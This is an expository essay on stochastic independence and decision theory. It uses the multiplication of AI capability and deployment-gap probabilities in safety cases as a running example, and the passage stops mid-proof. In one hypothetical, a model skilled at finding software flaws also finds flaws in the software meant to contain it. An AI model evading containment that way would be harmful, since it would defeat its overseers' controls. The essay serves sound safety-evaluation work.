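# Stochastic independence and the multiplication of AI evaluation results

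## What it means to multiply two evaluation results

Two events are stochastically independent when the probability that both occur equals the product of their individual probabilities. For example, if two independent dice rolls each have a 1/6 chance of landing six, the chance of a double six is 1/36. People who evaluate AI models rely on the same rule, often without stating it, when they multiply the results of separate tests of a model.

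Those tests fall into two kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers draw out its abilities as fully as possible, for instance whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. A deployment-context test examines how the model, its safeguards and its users behave in the setting where people use it or will use it. An assessment needs both, because serious harm generally requires both a dangerous ability and safeguards that fail to contain it. A safety case, a kind of document long used in aviation and nuclear power, combines the two kinds of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

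Suppose an evaluator has finished both kinds of test on one model. Let C stand for "the model has the dangerous capability" and G for "the deployment setting leaves a gap through which it could do harm". The capability tests lead her to give C a probability of 0.20, and the tests of the deployment setting lead her to give G a probability of 0.10. Serious harm requires both, so she multiplies and reports 0.02, one chance in fifty. That figure, together with the two she started from, fixes a whole table:

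| If C and G are independent | G | No G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| No C | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

But her two starting figures fit this table just as well:

| If C and G tend to go together | G | No G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| No C | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The totals are identical, but the joint hazard is now four times as likely. This could happen if the dangerous capability is skill at finding weaknesses in software. A model with that skill may also be good at finding weaknesses in the software meant to contain it, which would make a usable gap more likely with a capable model than with a weak one. We can't tell whether this is so from 0.20 and 0.10 alone, because they are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 0.10.

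Writers on AI safety do multiply in this way, usually with a warning. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply a "product method" that multiplies the confidence in each part of an argument to get the confidence in the whole. Even when the method is valid, an argument with seven parts needs a confidence of about 0.993 in each to reach 0.95 overall. The method also assumes that the parts are mutually independent, which they doubt is true of their own example. One claim in it concerns how fast a developer detects a new kind of cyberattack, and another how fast it takes the system offline, but both may depend on the same budget and team. The assumption matters more as the number of factors grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the arithmetic for safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1: if the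 failures are independent, ten techniques all fail together with probability 0.0000000001. *SAGE* (2026), on layered guardrails for generative models, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", since layers that share training data or a base model fail together.

Dependence can make the probability of joint success higher than the product. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a caregiver robot with three safety layers, which meet their requirements with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The product is 0.787, but the probability that all three succeed is 0.857, because each later layer does better when the earlier ones have succeeded. When events tend to occur together, multiplying their probabilities understates the chance that they all happen, which means underestimating the danger if the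 events are hazards and the reliability if they are successes.

### The terms

In probability theory, an event is anything that may or may not be the case and that has a probability, so C and G are events even though neither is something that happens. Under Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, no probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, these rules let one compute new probabilities from old ones but hardly restrict the starting probabilities. Both of the tables above obey the axioms. Independence is an extra property that some events have under some probabilities. Mongin (2019), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, finds it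 odd that independence is not part of the definition of a probability, even though the laws of large numbers and much of statistics need it.

The totals at the edges of each table are marginal probabilities, one for each possibility taken alone. The four inner cells hold joint probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another, and it comes from dividing a joint probability by a marginal one:

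P(G given C) = P(C and G) / P(C), provided P(C) is above zero.

In the independent table this is 0.02/0.20, or 0.10, the same as the overall probability of G. In the dependent table it is 0.08/0.20, or 0.40, while the probability of a gap given that the model lacks the capability is only 0.02/0.80, or 0.025. Rearranging the formula gives a rule that holds for any two events, independent or not: P(C and G) = P(C) × P(G given C). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends this rule to developers who want to attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case. To use it, the evaluator would need the probability of a gap given that the model has the capability, but her deployment tests gave her only the overall probability of a gap.

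Each test has a source of uncertainty, which is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities about one question. Here one source has the members "C" and "no C", and the other has "G" and "no G". The product state space is the set of all pairs with one member from each source, which correspond to the four inner cells of the table. Mongin's example is a corn producer who must choose how much land to farm while unsure of both the climate and the demand at harvest. For the producer, a state of the world is a climate paired with a level of demand.

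Two sources are independent when the multiplication rule holds for every pair of events drawn from them. With two possibilities on each side, a single check is enough. If P(C and G) equals P(C) × P(G), the other three joint probabilities must be products as well. With more possibilities, one check can mislead. Suppose the evaluator distinguishes no capability (probability 0.50), partial capability (0.30) and full capability (0.20), and their joint probabilities with a gap are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02. Full capability and the gap satisfy the rule, since 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Partial capability and the gap don't, since their joint probability is 0.06 and independence would require 0.03. If the evaluator later decides that partial capability is dangerous too, she can't find the probability of a dangerous capability together with a gap by multiplying.

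### A score is not yet a probability

A capability test yields a score, perhaps 6 tasks solved out of 40, and a deployment-context test yields a frequency, perhaps 3 safeguard failures in 1,000 attempts. A probability of C, such as 0.20, is a judgement that someone draws from the score. It may be higher than 6/40 because the testers may not have found the best prompts and tools, or lower because the test tasks are easier than the real ones. Multiplying the raw results, 0.15 by 0.003, would not give the probability of C and G, whatever one assumes about independence.

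Such a judgement can take considerable work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI models help attackers. One of their measures was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The best model they considered completed 55% of them, but that figure doesn't give the probability that a ransomware gang will get into a company's network. So they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, for models able to solve increasingly hard tasks, how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each step of an attack. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each item, discussed their differences, and then estimated again. Murray and colleagues then multiplied the probabilities, but they had asked for the probability of each step given success at the step before, so they were applying the general rule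 and not taking the product of marginals. Even so, they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

A process like this produces a degree of belief. The 0.20 and 0.10 in the running example are also degrees of belief, which the evaluator holds on the basis of her evidence. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying within an hour is a different sort of quantity. Even when it is valid to multiply two chances, it may not be valid to multiply someone's degrees of belief about them.

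### What "independent" can mean

Much of the trouble comes from the word "independent", which in AI governance usually describes an evaluation that a separate organisation carries out. Buhl and colleagues use the word this way when they propose that an "independent third party" review a safety case. Such a reviewer is useful, chiefly because a developer has a motive to find its own product safe. But results from separate organisations can easily be far from stochastically independent.

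Two firms with no common owner, staff or funding each test the same model for the same dangerous capability, and neither sees the other's results. Both use the same public set of tasks, and there is a 0.10 chance that the solutions leaked into the model's training data. If they did, each firm will report the capability with probability 0.95; if they did not, with probability 0.05. Each firm therefore has a 0.14 chance of reporting it, and the product rule would put the chance that both do at about 0.02. If the possible leak is the only link between the firms, the correct figure is 0.10 × 0.95² + 0.90 × 0.05², or about 0.09. Once one firm has reported the capability, the probability that the other will do so rises from 0.14 to 0.66. The second report therefore adds much less evidence than it seems to, even though no one colluded. Spiekermann and Dietrich (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*,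 make the general point about people who form opinions separately. They distinguish four notions of independence, and which of them applies depends on the evidence that people share and on the causal network in which they form their views.

Causal independence means that neither event influences the other. A model's capability and a gap in its deployment setting might have no effect on each other, while a rushed release makes both more likely. C and G would then be causally independent but stochastically dependent. Causally linked events can also be stochastically independent. For example, a capable model may be better at finding gaps, so its developer may take more care to close them. If these two effects cancelled exactly, the product would still be correct.

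Informational independence means that learning whether one event occurred does not change the probability you assign to the other. This sense is the closest to the mathematics. If learning C does not change the probability of G, then P(G given C) = P(G), and multiplying both sides by P(C) gives the product rule. (The product rule still applies when C has probability zero, although the conditional probability is then undefined.) According to Mongin, probability textbooks often mix the causal and informational readings, and sometimes bring in logical independence too, which requires only that neither event entails or excludes the other. C and G are logically independent in both tables, since all four cells are possible, so that condition cannot distinguish the tables. Under the informational reading, independence depends on the evidence a person has, so two evaluators with different evidence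 can disagree about whether C and G are independent without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

### Acts, preferences and expected utility

The difference between 0.02 and 0.08 matters because people act on it, and one might also hope to find a reason for multiplying in decision theory, the theory of rational action. Decision theory describes an act by the consequence it yields in each state of the world. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home. The boat is worth 200 if it proves seaworthy and 20 if it doesn't, and home is worth 100 either way. At even odds the boat averages 110, so it ranks above home. The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each consequence is by the agent's own standards. Ranking acts by subjective expected utility, or SEU, means ranking them by this kind of average, with the agent's own probabilities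 as the weights.

A preference, in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) adopts, is a comparative judgement: an agent who prefers one option to another takes it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. The standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that someone who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c. It has an "independence axiom" as well, which shares nothing with stochastic independence except the name. That axiom concerns gambles. If you prefer one gamble to another, it requires you to keep that preference when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. It puts no condition on whether two events go together. (Savage's third postulate, which goes by "event independence", is another namesake.)

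Suppose now that the evaluator's advice decides whether the developer releases the model or withholds it, with these utilities:

| | C and G | C only | G only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −190 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding has an expected utility of 0 whatever the probabilities. Releasing has an expected utility of 10 − 200p, where p is the joint probability of C and G, and breaks even at p = 0.05. An evaluator who multiplies the probabilities of C and G gets p = 0.02 and an expected utility of +6, and recommends release. A colleague who uses the dependent table has p = 0.08, gets −6 and recommends against release. Both give C a probability of 0.20 and G a probability of 0.10, use the same utilities, and rank acts by expected utility.

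## What Savage's axioms establish, and why independence is not part of it

The evaluator who multiplies and the colleague who uses the dependent table give opposite advice, which raises the question of whether one of them is irrational. The standard theory to consult is in the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). Savage began with an agent's preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities. He laid down seven postulates that those preferences should satisfy and proved that anyone who satisfies them ranks acts by subjective expected utility. He meant the postulates mainly as a standard "to police my own decisions for consistency", and only secondarily as a prediction of what people do.

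### The seven postulates

The agent in Savage's theory has preferences among all acts, including absurd ones, because any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act. An event is null if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in states where it holds, which amounts to treating it as virtually impossible.

| | What it requires | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent ranks all acts in a single order, with ties allowed and no cycles. | Numbers can represent preferences only if the preferences form an order. |
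| P2 | If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. | It gives her a definite preference conditional on an event, and makes probabilities add. |
| P3 | Learning that a non-null event holds never changes how she ranks consequences. | One utility scale can serve for every state. |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. | Her bets show which event she thinks more probable. |
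| P5 | She prefers at least one consequence to another. | It excludes an agent who doesn't care what happens. |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, then for any consequence she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that inserting the consequence there, in either act, leaves her preference as it was. | It turns comparisons of probability into exact numbers. |
| P7 | If, given some event, she likes every consequence of one act at least as much as the whole of another, she does not prefer the other given that event; the same holds with the directions reversed. | It extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many consequences. |

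P2 is usually called "the sure-thing principle", though Savage used that name for a looser idea from which he drew P2. For example, if a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, then he should buy it without knowing who will win.

P3 depends on describing consequences fully enough. Someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic may change her mind on hearing that there is no water nearby. Savage replies that the consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket, rather than simply owning a bathing suit, and news about the location shouldn't change how she ranks them. To illustrate P4, he imagines someone about to open two eggs, one brown and one white, who wins a dollar if the egg she picks turns out to be good.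 If she picks the brown egg when the prize is a dollar, she should also pick it when the prize is a penny.

P6 is probably the most demanding of the seven postulates. Savage defends it by imagining that you would rather bet on one event than on another. You could then toss a coin so many times that adding any single sequence of heads and tails to the less favoured event would not change your mind. But P6 also rules out any consequence so bad that no odds would make it worth risking for a small gain. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, considers an agent who accepts the other six postulates and refuses to bet her life against a penny at any finite odds. Representing her preferences requires probabilities or utilities that include infinitely small or infinitely large numbers.

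Savage's theorem says that if an agent's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there are a probability P and a utility u such that, for any acts f and g,

she prefers f to g exactly when the P-average of u(f) exceeds the P-average of u(g).

There is only one such P, but the utility is unique only up to scale and origin. If u works, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. In the release decision, one could multiply the utilities 10, 0 and −190 by three and add five without changing anyone's advice. The theorem also guarantees that every event has a part with any chosen fraction of its probability, so an event of probability 0.20 contains one of probability 0.05.

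### Why the probabilities add

The P in the theorem is additive mostly because of P2, although addition appears in none of the seven postulates. Suppose an agent would rather stake a prize on "C and G" than on "G without C". Neither bet pays if the model has the capability and there is no gap. If both bets are changed to pay the prize in that case, they still agree there, so P2 requires her preference to stay the same. But the first bet now pays whenever C is true, and the second pays when exactly one of C and G is true. She must therefore think C more probable than "exactly one of C and G".

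If an event D excludes both A and B, then A is more probable than B exactly when "A or D" is more probable than "B or D". Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, list this property among the consequences of the first five postulates. They also study a decision rule that uses a kind of median instead of the average used in expected utility. That rule violates P2, and the property above can fail under it. An agent following the rule may rank "A or D" below "B or D" but "A or E" above "B or E", even though neither D nor E overlaps with A or B.

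This property concerns only the order of events. Savage uses P6 to get from that order to numbers. He divides the states into n events of nearly equal probability, counts how many of them together are still no more probable than A, and divides the count by n. P(A) is the limit of this fraction as n grows. If A and B exclude each other, the count for "A or B" differs from the sum of their separate counts by at most two, and this difference divided by n goes to zero as n grows. The order alone would not have been enough. Domotor (1969), in *Probabilistic Relational Structures and Their Applications*, recounts that Bruno de Finetti's earlier conditions on such an ordering were necessary but not sufficient for a numerical probability.

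No similar argument shows that probabilities multiply. Adding probabilities requires only comparing two bets before and after the same change to both. Multiplying them requires the probability of G given C to equal its probability given not C, so the agent must have the same attitude to bets on G under both suppositions. P2 ensures that she has a definite ranking of acts given C and another given not C, but it doesn't connect the two. P3 connects them only for acts that yield the same consequence whatever happens.

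Take the dependent table and offer a prize either on G or on a spinner landing in a marked fifth of its circle. Given C, the gap has probability 0.40, so the agent bets on the gap. Given no C, it has probability 0.025, so she bets on the spinner. Her ranking of the two bets reverses, and she has broken none of the seven postulates. (The invariance condition that Mongin adds to the theory forbids this reversal.)

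### Two agents who satisfy every postulate

We can prove that the postulates leave independence open by giving an example of two agents who satisfy all of them but disagree about independence. The evaluator and her colleague can be those agents after one addition to the example, which is needed because P6 fails when the only states are the four cells of the table. The evaluator prefers release to withholding by 6 units of expected utility, but the cell "neither C nor G" has probability 0.72 and cannot be divided. If release led to the consequence worth −190 in that cell, its expected utility would fall by 0.72 × 200 = 144, and her preference would reverse.

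So we give both agents a spinner whose pointer can stop at any point on a circle of circumference 1. A state of the world is now one of the four cells paired with a stopping point. Both agents regard the pointer as fair whichever cell obtains, so the probability of a cell together with an arc is the cell's probability times the arc's length. The evaluator uses the independent table for the cell probabilities, and her colleague uses the dependent one. The possible consequences are still the three from the release decision, with utilities −190, 0 and 10, and each agent ranks all acts by expected utility.

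(A technical point needs care here, because Savage gives a probability to every set of states, including sets of stopping points too irregular to have a length. He notes that one can extend length to all such sets if one asks only that the probabilities of finitely many exclusive events add up. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, shows that in Savage's model the probability cannot also add over infinite sequences of events.)

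Both agents pass every test:

- P1 holds because each act has a number, its expected utility, and numbers form an order.
- P2 holds because expected utility is a sum of one part from inside the event and one from outside. If two acts agree outside, the outside parts are equal and cancel.
- P3 holds because the difference between two constant consequences, within an event B, is P(B) times the difference between their utilities. When P(B) is positive, this has the same sign as the difference in utility.
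- P4 holds because the difference between betting on A and betting on B is P(A) − P(B), multiplied by what the prize adds to utility. A different prize changes the size of the result and never its sign.
- P5 holds because 10 is more than 0.
- P6 holds because of the spinner. Changing an act on an event of probability 1/n moves its expected utility by at most 200/n. Release and withholding differ by 6 for both agents, so 34 equal arcs are enough, since 200/34 is about 5.9. A closer pair of acts needs more arcs.
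- P7 holds because there are only three consequences. The average utility of an act can't be lower than that of its worst consequence or higher than that of its best.

The evaluator treats C and G as independent, and her colleague does not. He would have to violate one of the postulates if they implied independence, and she would have to violate one if they ruled it out.

The proof doesn't depend on the values 0.02 and 0.08, and it would work for any joint probability that the marginals allow. For a finite set of consequences, Wikiwand's *Savage's subjective expected utility model* states that satisfying P1 to P6 is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a non-constant utility and a finely divisible probability. This equivalence holds whether or not the joint probability equals the product of the marginals.

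### The order of events does not settle independence either

In general, independence can't be defined from an agent's ranking of events by probability, even if the agent has ranked every event. Suppes and Alechina (1994) prove this in *The Definability of the Qualitative Independence of Events*. They describe the result as folklore that nobody, to their knowledge, had written down.

Suppes and Alechina's proof uses a method due to the logician Alessandro Padoa. The method shows that certain notions are not enough to define another by finding two cases in which those notions agree and the other differs. Suppes and Alechina take four basic possibilities, a, b, c and d, and weight them in two ways, with all weights in eightieths.

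| Event | Weights 10, 15, 22, 33 | Weights 10, 16, 21, 33 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 |
| b | 15 | 16 |
| c | 22 | 21 |
| a or b | 25 | 26 |
| a or c | 32 | 31 |
| d | 33 | 33 |
| b or c | 37 | 37 |
| a or d | 43 | 43 |
| a, b or c | 47 | 47 |
| b or d | 48 | 49 |
| c or d | 55 | 54 |
| a, b or d | 58 | 59 |
| a, c or d | 65 | 64 |
| b, c or d | 70 | 70 |
| all four | 80 | 80 |

Both columns increase all the way down, so two agents with these weights would agree on every comparison between events. Now take the events {a, b} and {b, d}, which occur together only when b does. With the weights 10, 15, 22 and 33, the product of their probabilities is

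25/80 × 48/80 = 1200/6400 = 15/80,

which is exactly the probability of b. The events are independent. With the weights 10, 16, 21 and 33, the product is

26/80 × 49/80 = 1274/6400, or about 0.199,

while the probability of b is 16/80, or 0.200. The difference is tiny, but independence requires equality, and so these events are dependent. The same ordering goes with independence in one case and dependence in the other.

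Many other weightings give the same ordering. Moving an amount t from c to b leaves the order of events unchanged for any t from 0 to 1. Independence of {a, b} and {b, d} would then require (25 + t)(48 + t) = 80(15 + t), which reduces to t² = 7t and holds within that range only at t = 0. Such freedom in the weights is typical of finite cases. *Necessary and Sufficient Qualitative Axioms for Conditional Probability* describes the probabilities that fit such an ordering as forming a convex polyhedron, a solid region in which any mixture of two members is also a member, whereas the product rule is a single equation.

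The agents could also report which events they consider independent, as Suppes and Alechina allow. Their theorem assumes that the independence relation obeys seven axioms from the work of Terrence Fine. For example, independence must be mutual, and an event independent of B must also be independent of B's not occurring. Ordinary probabilistic independence obeys all seven under either set of weights, so the axioms don't help us choose between the two sets.

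### What an agent's preferences can reveal

An agent's preferences can show whether she treats two events as independent. The theorem of Suppes and Alechina is about finitely many possibilities, where several probabilities can share an ordering. Savage's postulates require infinitely many possibilities, and under them the probability is unique. If we add a spinner to the four possibilities, the two sets of weights no longer give the same ranking. If each agent must stake a prize either on b or on the spinner landing in an arc of length 0.19, an agent for whom b has probability 15/80, or 0.1875, picks the arc, and an agent for whom b has probability 0.20 picks b.

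The same procedure distinguishes the evaluator from her colleague. For each of them, we find the arc they regard as exactly as good a bet as C, then do the same for G and for "C and G". Both give arcs of 0.20 for C and 0.10 for G, but for the joint event she gives 0.02 and he gives 0.08. Her joint value is the product of the other two, so she treats the events as independent, and he does not. Finding this difference requires a bet on the combination, because any number of bets on C alone and G alone would leave it undetected.

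P1 also requires an evaluator who has thought only about the marginals to rank every pair of acts, including a bet on "C and G" against a bet on each possible arc. In Savage's theory, she must therefore assign a probability to "C and G", though the postulates allow any figure from 0 to 0.10.

### Savage's complaints, and theories that add independence

Savage was aware of the gap. On page 44 of the 1972 edition, right after defining independence by the multiplication rule, he says he can find nothing corresponding to it in qualitative probability, the theory of which events are more probable than which. He calls this "surprising and unfortunate" because independence has strong intuitive appeal. He explains that his ordering can compare two events, or two events given the same third event, but has no general way to compare A given B with E given F. To say that G is as probable given C as it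 is given that C does not occur, we need that kind of comparison. Savage knew that Bernard Koopman had built a system that allowed it, but he did not pursue the idea because qualitative probability interested him mainly as a step towards numbers.

He returns to the subject on page 91, for a different reason. In any practical decision, what we treat as a consequence is really an opening to further acts, with a value that depends on how the rest of the world turns out. Savage calls a decision problem simplified in this way a small world. He found that an agent's preferences in a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probability. Suppose that money is worth twice as much to the evaluator if the model has the dangerous capability as it is otherwise. Her real probability for C is 0.20, but by Savage's formula her bets for money will show

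(0.20 × 2) / (0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 1) = 1/3.

Savage thought the danger of being misled in this way was remote, but still "ground for caution". It doesn't arise when the events are independent of whatever makes the prizes valuable, as the numbers drawn in a lottery normally are. This is why he wanted "a simple qualitative personal description of independence between events".

The same distortion can affect bets on combinations. If money is worth twice as much only when C and G are both true, an evaluator who regards them as independent will bet as though their joint probability were 0.039. Her bets imply marginals of about 0.216 and 0.118, whose product is only 0.025, so an observer would conclude that she thinks the two events are linked.

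Later writers repaired the qualitative theory by letting the agent make more kinds of comparison. Domotor studied comparisons of the form "A given B is no more probable than E given F", and gave axioms for an independence relation between events, and for another between experiments, as groundwork for a theory of information. Suppes and Alechina report that he defined the independence of events through an ordering of pairs, which ranks (A, B) by the product of the probabilities of A and B. A and B are independent when (A, B) ties with the pair formed by "A and B" and a certain event. For the evaluator, the product is 0.02 both for (C, G) and for the pair formed by "C and G" and a certain event. For her colleague, the product for the second pair is 0.08, so the two pairs do not tie.

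Fine took independence as a basic relation alongside the ordering and gave it the axioms that Suppes and Alechina later used. His axioms ensure that the joint probability of independent events depends only on their separate probabilities, through some fixed rule, but not that this rule is multiplication. *Qualitative independence in probability theory* (Luce and Narens, 1978) belongs to the same group of early attempts, which Mongin describes as adding a special relation for independence to the qualitative theory.

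Suppes and Alechina's solution is to let the agent compare bundles of tickets as well as events. A ticket on A pays one unit if A occurs and nothing otherwise, and a sure ticket always pays one unit. Five axioms on these comparisons determine a unique probability, even with finitely many possibilities. In the four-letter example, 16 tickets on {a, b} are worth exactly 5 sure tickets under the weights 10, 15, 22 and 33, but 5.2 under the other weights. Comparing bundles therefore distinguishes the two sets of weights, which the ordering of events could not do.

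They can then define independence without mentioning multiplication of probabilities. Suppose that m sure tickets are worth at least as much as n tickets on A, and m′ sure tickets at least as much as n′ tickets on B. If A and B are independent, mm′ sure tickets must be worth at least as much as nn′ tickets on "A and B". The same must hold with "at most" in place of "at least", for all whole numbers m, m′, n and n′. In the running example, 5 tickets on C are worth one sure ticket, and so are 10 tickets on G. Independence therefore requires 50 tickets on "C and G" to be worth one sure ticket, as they are for the evaluator but not for her colleague, who values them at four. Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019), in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, make a related extension to earlier systems, which compared single events, by comparing finite sequences of events.

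In Suppes and Alechina's system, both the colleague and the evaluator satisfy all five axioms. The system can express that C and G are independent, but leaves the agent to judge whether they are. Mongin thinks theories of this kind answer Savage's complaint on page 44. He thinks the complaint on page 91 still stands, because he reads it as a request for a condition on preferences among acts, and these theories start from comparisons of probability.

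## The preference condition that makes the joint probability a product

Suppose an agent sees no connection between two sources of uncertainty. If she learns how one of them turned out, she has no reason to change her ranking of bets on the other. Mongin (*Philosophy of Science*, 2020) makes this a requirement on preferences, and he takes it to be the kind of condition Savage wanted. An agent who meets it, along with a few milder requirements, maximises expected utility, and her joint probabilities are products of her marginals.

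### Preferences on rows and columns

Mongin assumes finitely many states. Each state is a pair (s, t), and each source has at least two possibilities. Consequences are amounts of money and can be any real number. An act is then a table of numbers with one row for each s and one column for each t. In the running example, the rows are "C" and "no C", the columns are "G" and "no G", and any four numbers in the cells make an act.

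He makes two background assumptions about the agent. First, her preferences over acts are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if she strictly prefers one act to another, she still does after a small enough change in the payments. Second, she prefers more money to less in every cell, with the other cells held fixed.

Suppose one pair of payments, (5, 0), pays 5 if there is a gap and 0 if there isn't, and another, (0, 1), pays 0 if there is a gap and 1 if there isn't. To find the agent's conditional preference between them given C, we write each pair into the C row of its own table, fill the other row of both tables with the same numbers, and ask which table she prefers. The same method works for the "no C" row and for the columns.

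Under this definition, she prefers (5, 0) given C if she prefers it for some way of filling the other row, but a different filling might reverse her preference. Mongin therefore requires the conditional preferences on every row and every column to be complete and transitive. They are complete and transitive exactly when the filling makes no difference, a property economists call separability. Separability also implies a form of dominance, which says that if the agent likes one act at least as much as another given each row, and strictly more given some row, she must prefer it overall.

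The agent's preferences must also satisfy invariance, which means that she ranks pairs of payments the same way on every row and the same way on every column. Her preferences on a row are about bets on the gap, since C is fixed there, and her preferences on a column are about bets on the capability.

Learning about the capability can still change what an agent with invariant preferences chooses. In the release decision, the evaluator who multiplies prefers release. If she learned that C was true, the expected utility of release would be 0.10 × (−190) + 0.90 × 10 = −10, and she would withhold. If she learned that C was false, she would still release. This doesn't violate invariance, because release yields −190 or 10 in the C row and 10 in both cells of the other row, and invariance concerns how she ranks the same payoffs in different rows. She would violate it if she ranked (−190, 10) below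 (0, 0) given C and above it given no C.

### Theorem 1

Under the two background assumptions, Mongin proves that these statements are equivalent:

- The agent's conditional preferences on each row and each column are complete and transitive, the row preferences are invariant, and so are the column preferences.
- There are a continuous, increasing utility function u and probabilities p and q, positive for every s and every t, such that the agent ranks acts by

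V(x) = the sum, over all s and t, of p(s) × q(t) × u(x(s, t)).

Here x(s, t) is the payment in cell (s, t). The probabilities p and q are unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin, as in Savage's theorem. Other axioms also lead to a product probability. *Subjective Expected Utility Through Stochastic Independence* (Grabisch, Monet and Vergopoulos, 2022), for example, gives one such set.

It is easy to see why the formula implies the conditions. For an act that pays a and b in the C row, and c and d in the other, the formula becomes

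V = p(C) × [q(G)u(a) + q(no G)u(b)] + p(no C) × [q(G)u(c) + q(no G)u(d)].

Each bracket gives the value of one row. The brackets have the same form, so the agent ranks pairs of payments the same way in both rows. Collecting the terms by column instead, with q(G) and q(no G) outside the brackets, gives the same result for columns.

### A reversal in the dependent table

We can treat the two pairs of payments above as bets and assume, for simplicity, that utility equals money. The gap bet pays 5 if G, and the no-gap bet pays 1 if not G. Their expected values depend on the probability of a gap in each row. The evaluator puts that probability at 0.10 in both rows. Her colleague, who uses the dependent table, puts it at 0.40 given C and 0.025 given no C.

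| | Gap bet | No-gap bet |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, given C | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Evaluator, given no C | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Colleague, given C | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Colleague, given no C | 0.125 | 0.975 |

The evaluator prefers the no-gap bet in both rows. Her colleague prefers the gap bet given C and the no-gap bet given no C, so his row preferences are not invariant. He meets all the other conditions of Theorem 1 because he maximises expected utility.

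Without knowing whether C is true, both value the gap bet at 0.50 and the no-gap bet at 0.90. If they could find out before choosing, the colleague would take the gap bet if C is true and the no-gap bet if it is false, with an expected gain of 0.20 × 2.00 + 0.80 × 0.975 = 1.18. That is 0.28 more than he expects without the information, so he would pay up to 0.28 to see the capability result first. The evaluator would pay nothing, because she would choose the no-gap bet either way. Mongin describes invariance as the condition that knowing one component of the state doesn't improve the agent's decisions about the other.

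For this test to work, the gap bet's prize of 5 has to be larger than the no-gap bet's prize of 1. If both bets paid 1, the colleague would choose the no-gap bet in both rows, because he thinks a gap is less likely than not even for a capable model. If the gap bet pays z instead, the evaluator switches to it in both rows when z exceeds 9. Her colleague switches at 1.5 given C and at 39 given no C, so his preference reverses between the rows for any prize between 1.5 and 39.

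The range is narrower when the dependence is weaker. If the joint probability of C and G were 0.021 instead of 0.02, a reversal would occur only for prizes between about 8.5 and 9.1. But invariance must hold for every possible pair of payments, so it rules out even this slight departure from the product.

The columns lead to the same conclusion. In the dependent table, C has probability 0.80 given a gap and about 0.13 given no gap. The colleague would therefore prefer 2 if C to 1 if not C when there is a gap (expected values of 1.6 and 0.2), but would prefer the reverse when there is no gap (about 0.27 and 0.87).

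Mongin locates independence in the invariance condition because of reversals like these. If an agent draws an inference from one source to the other, some pair of bets will show it. A reversal doesn't prove such an inference, though, because preferences can also differ between rows for reasons unrelated to belief. The condition also captures only the informational sense of independence. A real causal link between capability and gaps doesn't affect an evaluator's preferences unless she knows of it and takes it into account.

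### Why the conditions are enough

The conditions in Theorem 1 involve neither addition nor multiplication, so it is surprising that they lead to a sum of products. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, had already proved the underlying result for tables of numbers in general. The rows and columns might be people and states of the world, or dates and goods. They were mainly interested in how a society should rank uncertain prospects, and the two sources of uncertainty were a further application. In their version, the agent only has to rank a set of feasible tables rather than every conceivable one, provided the set has no gaps of certain kinds.

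In the running example the proof has three steps. The first shows that if the rows and columns are separable, so is every set of cells. The economist W. M. Gorman proved that if two overlapping sets of cells are separable, their union and intersection are too, as long as the payments in them matter to the agent. The C row and the G column overlap in the cell "C and G", so the set of all cells except "neither" is separable. By the same argument, so is the set of all cells except "C and G". These two sets overlap in the diagonal pair "C only" and "G only", so that pair is also separable. The remaining sets follow in the same way. This step needs at least two rows and two columns.

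The second step uses a theorem of Gérard Debreu. When every set of cells is separable, a continuous preference order has an additive form, which means that the agent ranks acts by

f(a) + g(b) + h(c) + k(d),

where a, b, c and d are the payments for "C and G", "C only", "G only" and "neither". The four functions may be quite different from one another. At this stage there are no probabilities. A payment in one cell may count for little because the agent thinks the cell improbable, or because money is worth little to her there, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

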